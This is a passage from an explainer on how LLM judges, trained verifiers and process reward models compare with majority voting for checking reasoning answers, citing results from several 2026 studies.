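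Reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 catch most of the wrong answers, but the model then rejected nearly half of the correct ones. Tu and colleagues point out that flawed reasoning can still lead to the right answer, so a judge may be wrong to reject an answer because of a mistake in the reasoning. Strong judges could also be misled. All the judges accepted more answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1 than when it came from Qwen3-8B, a less capable model.

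Fluency affected the judges independently of the content. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning, such as one giving the length of the Earth's orbit. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91% to 61%, and GPT-4o's from 49% to 18%, though the answers hadn't changed. The judges in these tests had to give a verdict without reasoning first, which may have made them easier to mislead.

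Judges that do reason can make similar mistakes. *C2-Faith* (2026) examined how o4-mini judged altered steps in chains of thought. When it wrongly accepted a step, it tended to write that the step "directly follows". It more often missed altered steps with procedural words such as "let" or "substitute", and more often caught those with concrete mathematical expressions it could check.

### Trained scorers against majority voting

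Researchers now often train a model to judge explanations instead of prompting one to do so. The trained model, called a verifier or reward model, scores a whole solution or each of its steps. Trained verifiers can still beat majority voting, but the advantage depends on the task and on the model that writes the solutions.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to use a verifier. A math model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote the solutions, and a verifier with 7 billion parameters scored their steps. The five test sets covered math, science, commonsense and logic. The table gives accuracy in percent and the estimated computation per MATH problem in trillions of operations.

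| Method | MATH | Average of five sets | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 70.6 | 47.9 | 2 |
| Majority vote, 5 solutions | 75.2 | 53.0 | 9 |
| Majority vote, 25 solutions | 76.5 | 56.2 | 45 |
| Weighted vote, 5 solutions | 78.0 | 54.5 | 52 |
| Weighted vote, 25 solutions | 80.5 | 59.4 | 253 |
| Keeping only the highest-scoring steps | 77.4 | 46.0 | 339 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency | 81.1 | 63.1 | 290 |

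With the same 25 solutions, weighting the votes raised the average by 3.2 points. But scoring takes a lot of compute because the verifier is larger than the model it checks. Five weighted solutions took slightly more compute than 25 unweighted ones. They scored higher on MATH, which is closely related to the verifier's training data, but lower on each of the other four sets.

Building solutions only from the highest-scoring steps did worse on average than taking a single solution, despite using far more computation. This search relies on the verifier's scores even when they are wrong. Fadeeva and colleagues also note that a step that merely restates the problem can score well without making progress toward a solution.

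Their own method uses the scores less strictly. The model proposes a next step, and the program accepts it with a probability that depends on two scores, one for whether the step is correct and one for whether the solution is likely to end in the right answer. If the program rejects the step, the model proposes another, up to five in all. The method builds five solutions this way and takes a plain majority vote among their answers.

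The quality of the verifier matters as much as how it is used. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) compared six step-scoring models on MATH-500 by having each pick the best of up to 64 solutions. Averaged over three solution-writing models, majority voting scored 50.2%. Four of the six scorers beat it, with the best reaching 55.2%, and two did worse. Nearly all of the improvement was on solutions from the weaker models. With 64 solutions from Qwen2.5 7B, the strongest of the three, majority voting scored 70.6% and the best scorer 71.4%, while the other five scorers did worse than the vote.

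*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found the same pattern with a different scorer. Using this scorer to guide the search beat majority voting by 6.9% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but the effect was weaker for larger models. Scoring every step may also be unnecessary, since it did no better than scoring the whole solution in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025), which covered many subjects besides math.

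Answers can also be weighted without judging the content of the reasoning. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts a chain of thought partway through and has the model write the rest again. Correct answers reappear more often than wrong ones, so it gives more weight to answers that reappear. Across five reasoning models, this matched the highest accuracy of majority voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

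Simpler confidence signals from the model's own output have not beaten majority voting. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting votes by signals such as word probabilities, length and expressions of doubt. Across eight models and five datasets, with eight samples per question, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than majority voting. The weighted and majority votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. None of the seven methods used a separately trained verifier, so these results don't contradict the gains that Fadeeva and colleagues found.

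Althoubi also tested the assumption behind majority voting that wrong answers differ from one another. Qwen3 models can answer with or without long reasoning using the same weights. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched was 38% without reasoning and 51% with it. Majority voting can't remove a mistake that the model repeats. But reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, from 36.9% to 13.6% across both sizes of Qwen3 tested and all five datasets, which left fewer errors that any weighting method could correct.
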